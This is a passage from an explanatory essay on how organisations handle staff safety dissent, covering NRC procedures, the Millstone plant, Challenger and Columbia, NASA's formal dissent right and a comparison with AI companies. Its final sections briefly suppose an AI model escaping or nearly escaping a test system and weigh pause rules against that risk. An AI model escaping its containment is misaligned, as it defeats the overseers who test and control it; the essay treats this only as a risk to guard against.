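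The 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, almost ten months in total. Some cases took years, according to *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), a report on discussions with former NRC officials. The officials valued the process, and one recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. But they complained that the agency had historically given every case equal weight, however small the risk. Of the 26 people consulted, 20 had held management or commission posts, so the report reflects the views of those who receive dissent more than those who file it.

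Delay can make a dissent pointless. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded during a test. The reactor's licence let it run for up to 10 days with one generator. The plant's owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC approved both requests. Staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. A review that took 135 business days, or 27 weeks, would end after the 62 days had passed.

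#### Use and fear of reprisal

NRC staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency had about 2,800 employees in 2020, so that is at most about one filing a year for every 280 people. Most disagreements never need a formal process, but fear also keeps some people from filing.

NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal agency study that collected more than 20 years of survey results. In 1994 only 25% of respondents thought the climate favoured using the differing opinion process, and some described filing as "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up in general rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

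Some staff still worried about using the formal processes in 2015. About 62% said they would be willing to use them and 15% said they would not. Most of the unwilling (82%, or about 12% of all respondents) feared negative consequences. About a third of employees thought that filing harmed a career, and half did not know whether it did.

The evidence that filers suffered is weaker. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filings were the cause. The 2018 study concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was widespread. Lochbaum (2018), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disagreed in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* and published figures that the NRC had blacked out. Everyone who answered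 a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent. The NRC's definition of a "chilled" workplace depends on what several employees believe, so the agency could meet that definition even if it had punished nobody.

Congress later required the NRC to report on its response to the study. The next staff survey showed no improvement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) found that fewer than half of the answers about the dissent processes were favourable. Managers were much more positive than the people they supervised, so asking only managers whether a dissent procedure works will make it look better than it is.

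#### The 2026 changes

In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a differing opinion. Staff who review a case now work on nothing else until they finish. The agency also screens each case for its importance to safety and spends more time on the serious ones. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, reviews averaged 7.5 business days, down from 59.

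A faster answer is more useful to the filer, and two weeks of full-time work may be as thorough as six months of occasional work. The screening is riskier because engineers often disagree about how serious a problem is, and an official who rates it as minor at the start may have decided the dispute before the review begins. Two trials are also too few to show how the process would handle a complicated case.

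The changes come while the NRC is under political pressure. E&amp;E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a board steering the NRC's reform. A dissent procedure protects safety only if the people deciding cases are free to agree with the dissenter.

### Millstone

The NRC also has to deal with power plants whose workers are afraid to speak up. The best-known case is Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, objected that the company was moving too much hot fuel into a cooling pool at once when it refuelled a reactor. He argued with managers for many months before going to the NRC. TIME put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors had shut down.

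The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) described a plant where managers rarely admitted mistakes and tended to punish employees who raised concerns. Workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, and the agency saw this as a sign that the company's own channel for raising concerns had failed. Internal studies by Northeast, the plant's operator, had reached similar conclusions since 1991, but managers had not acted on them effectively.

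The order prohibited the company from restarting any reactor until it had a plan to resolve employees' concerns and protect the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent, NRC-approved organisation to oversee the plan. The overseers could go anywhere on the site, investigate complaints of harassment and survey the workers. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften the findings first. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, agreed not to take other jobs from Northeast for a year afterwards, which gave it less reason to flatter its client.

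Unit 3 restarted in July 1998. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended ending the oversight because employees' concerns were getting prompt and thorough investigations. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially. Surveys of employees and a review by another nuclear company also found improvement, which makes it less likely that allegations fell because workers had given up.

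The threat to keep the reactors closed probably had more effect than any fine. The NRC imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) reported that repair costs and lost revenue from the closed reactors nearly bankrupted the owner.

The regulator made mistakes too. NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced a new inquiry into dismissals at the plant in 1996. The agency's staff had first found that Northeast had probably dismissed people for raising safety concerns, then reversed that finding. In April 1999 the NRC concluded that discrimination had occurred in two of the three Millstone cases it reviewed. Workers therefore also needed someone to check the regulator, in this case its inspector general.

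After the events at the Millstone nuclear plant, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff (NRC, 1997) proposed using allegations as one measure of whether workers at a plant felt free to speak. More allegations from one plant may be a bad sign, because people often go to the regulator after their managers have failed them. This differs from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where more reports may be a good sign.

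### Challenger and Roger Boisjoly

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had leaked past some of the rings. That July, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. The company set up a team to study the seals, but he complained that the team lacked support.

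On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the next morning's launch of Challenger to be far colder than any earlier one. Boisjoly and his colleagues joined a conference call with NASA and recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, argued their case again. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so an executive in Utah signed it.

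Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objections. Managers below them had considered the matter settled and had not passed the objections on.

The engineers had also argued from incomplete data. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which were in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. The commission examined every flight and found heat damage to seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The engineers had only one evening, and an independent reviewer with a few days might have made this comparison.

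The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept minor seal damage over several years, and that the managers were not simply ignoring a known danger. If she was right, a right to object on the night before the launch would have come too late. The engineers needed someone from outside the project to question each earlier decision to keep flying.

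Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and contradicted his company's account. Thiokol then excluded him from important work on redesigning the seals, and colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave in 1986 and never returned. A federal court dismissed his lawsuits in 1988. That same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He later lectured on engineering ethics.

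McDonald also testified, and Thiokol demoted him. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the booster. Both engineers had warned Thiokol of the same danger, but McDonald recovered his career with help from outside the company.

### NASA's right of formal dissent

Seventeen years later, NASA managers again failed to act on engineers' concerns. A piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers refused. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it to the managers. The damaged wing failed during re-entry, killing all seven crew members.

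NASA staff have a formal right to dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or ask for a formal review. In a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to the head of NASA, and the agency must record the answer.

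NASA also strengthened its independent technical authorities, who are senior engineers, safety specialists and doctors outside a project's chain of command. The project manager does not control their budget, and a project needs their approval for an exception to a technical requirement. If these rules had existed in 1986, the objections to launching Challenger would have had a much better chance of reaching the officials who made the final decision. But a contractor's engineer might still have been in a weak position. In 2018 the GAO found that NASA's guidance did not make clear when whistleblower protections applied to its contractors' employees.

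NASA does not appear to publish yearly figures on formal dissents, so the evidence about their use comes from individual cases. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded that they opposed flying until engineers had changed some of the foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their arguments and overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, because a launch with a 5% chance of disaster will usually succeed too. The objections did reach the person responsible, and he had to answer them openly.

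A more recent case is less encouraging. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter they described as a formal dissent against budget and staff cuts. They also objected to changes that might weaken the technical authorities, and warned of a growing culture of silence. Many signed anonymously. The signatories do not represent all NASA staff, but some people who knew about the internal procedure evidently thought they also needed public attention.

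### What AI companies have

These systems succeed or fail for similar reasons. The person who receives a concern should have no stake in rejecting it. The dissenter needs a written answer, and protection that applies even if they are wrong. Someone outside the organisation must be able to step in if it ignores the answer or punishes the dissenter. None of the systems fully has all four features, but most AI companies fall further short. The table uses OpenAI as the example because its published policy is the most complete.

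| | ASRS | NRC differing opinions | NASA formal dissent | OpenAI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the concern | NASA, outside the airline | Panel with no authority over the filer | Higher management, with advice from technical authorities | Compliance team, with advice from experts |
| Answer | A receipt | Written decision with reasons | Recorded decision | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
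| Appeal | None | For employees | As far as the head of NASA | None |
| Protection | FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes | Ban on reprisal | Ban on reprisal | Ban on retaliation |
| Outsiders who can step in | FAA | Inspector general, Congress | Inspector general, Congress | California and federal authorities, mainly if the company breaks a law |

The last row matters most because the NRC could keep Millstone closed, but no American regulator has such clear authority over a frontier developer that has broken no law. The EU is closer to the nuclear approach, as its AI Office has been able to restrict or recall general-purpose models on the European market since August 2026.

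*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches human abilities could adapt the NRC's procedure. The paper distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that must try to resolve it, and recommends the latter for technical disputes. Internal auditors could serve on the review panel, and a surrogate could speak for a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous. A private company could adopt most of these measures without a new law.

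Even the NRC's new targets would be too slow for some AI disputes. The San Francisco engineer in the earlier example wanted her company to look for routes out of a test system before the test began. If the test were three days away, a decision in 11 business days would come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, with more senior people deciding whether to extend the pause. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

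Such a rule could also apply to risky tests. If a day's delay cost the company $1 million and an escape would cause $100 million of damage, a day's pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of escape by more than one percentage point. Staff could abuse the power to sabotage a project they disliked, so the paper would require senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour.

### Honest mistakes and challenges to strategy

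Sceptics can object that aviation is a misleading model for AI. When a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, the airline, the airport and the regulator all want it fixed, and the repair is cheap. An engineer who says her company should not release its next model is challenging its strategy, and if the company agrees, it could lose months of revenue and its lead over rivals. ASRS also protects pilots from the regulator's penalties for their own mistakes, whereas the engineer has made no mistake and needs protection from her employer.

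This objection is largely right. Challenger resembles the engineer's situation more closely than ASRS does, because NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule and Thiokol wanted to please its main customer. Managers overruled the engineers within hours. The NRC's procedure lets staff challenge important decisions, but the agency does not lose sales when it reverses one.

But many AI concerns are closer to a pilot's. An engineer might forget to switch on monitoring, misconfigure a test system or notice that a model nearly escaped from one. Companies could all learn from these mistakes, and they have little reason to hide them from one another if nobody can trace the reports. A neutral body could collect reports from the whole industry, remove the names of people and companies, and warn other developers about the same weakness. If such a system had existed in 1974, a warning about United's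 near miss could have saved Flight 514. Employers would also need to promise staff not to punish honest mistakes, because AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend.

An internal procedure can make managers hear an objection to their strategy and put their reasons in writing, but it cannot make them give up a profitable plan. The NRC acknowledges the limits of internal review by preserving its employees' right to go to the inspector general, Congress or the federal office that protects whistleblowers, whether or not they use the dissent process. OpenAI already lets its staff go to outside authorities. It could also answer each safety concern in writing, in a form that a dissatisfied engineer could show to a regulator.
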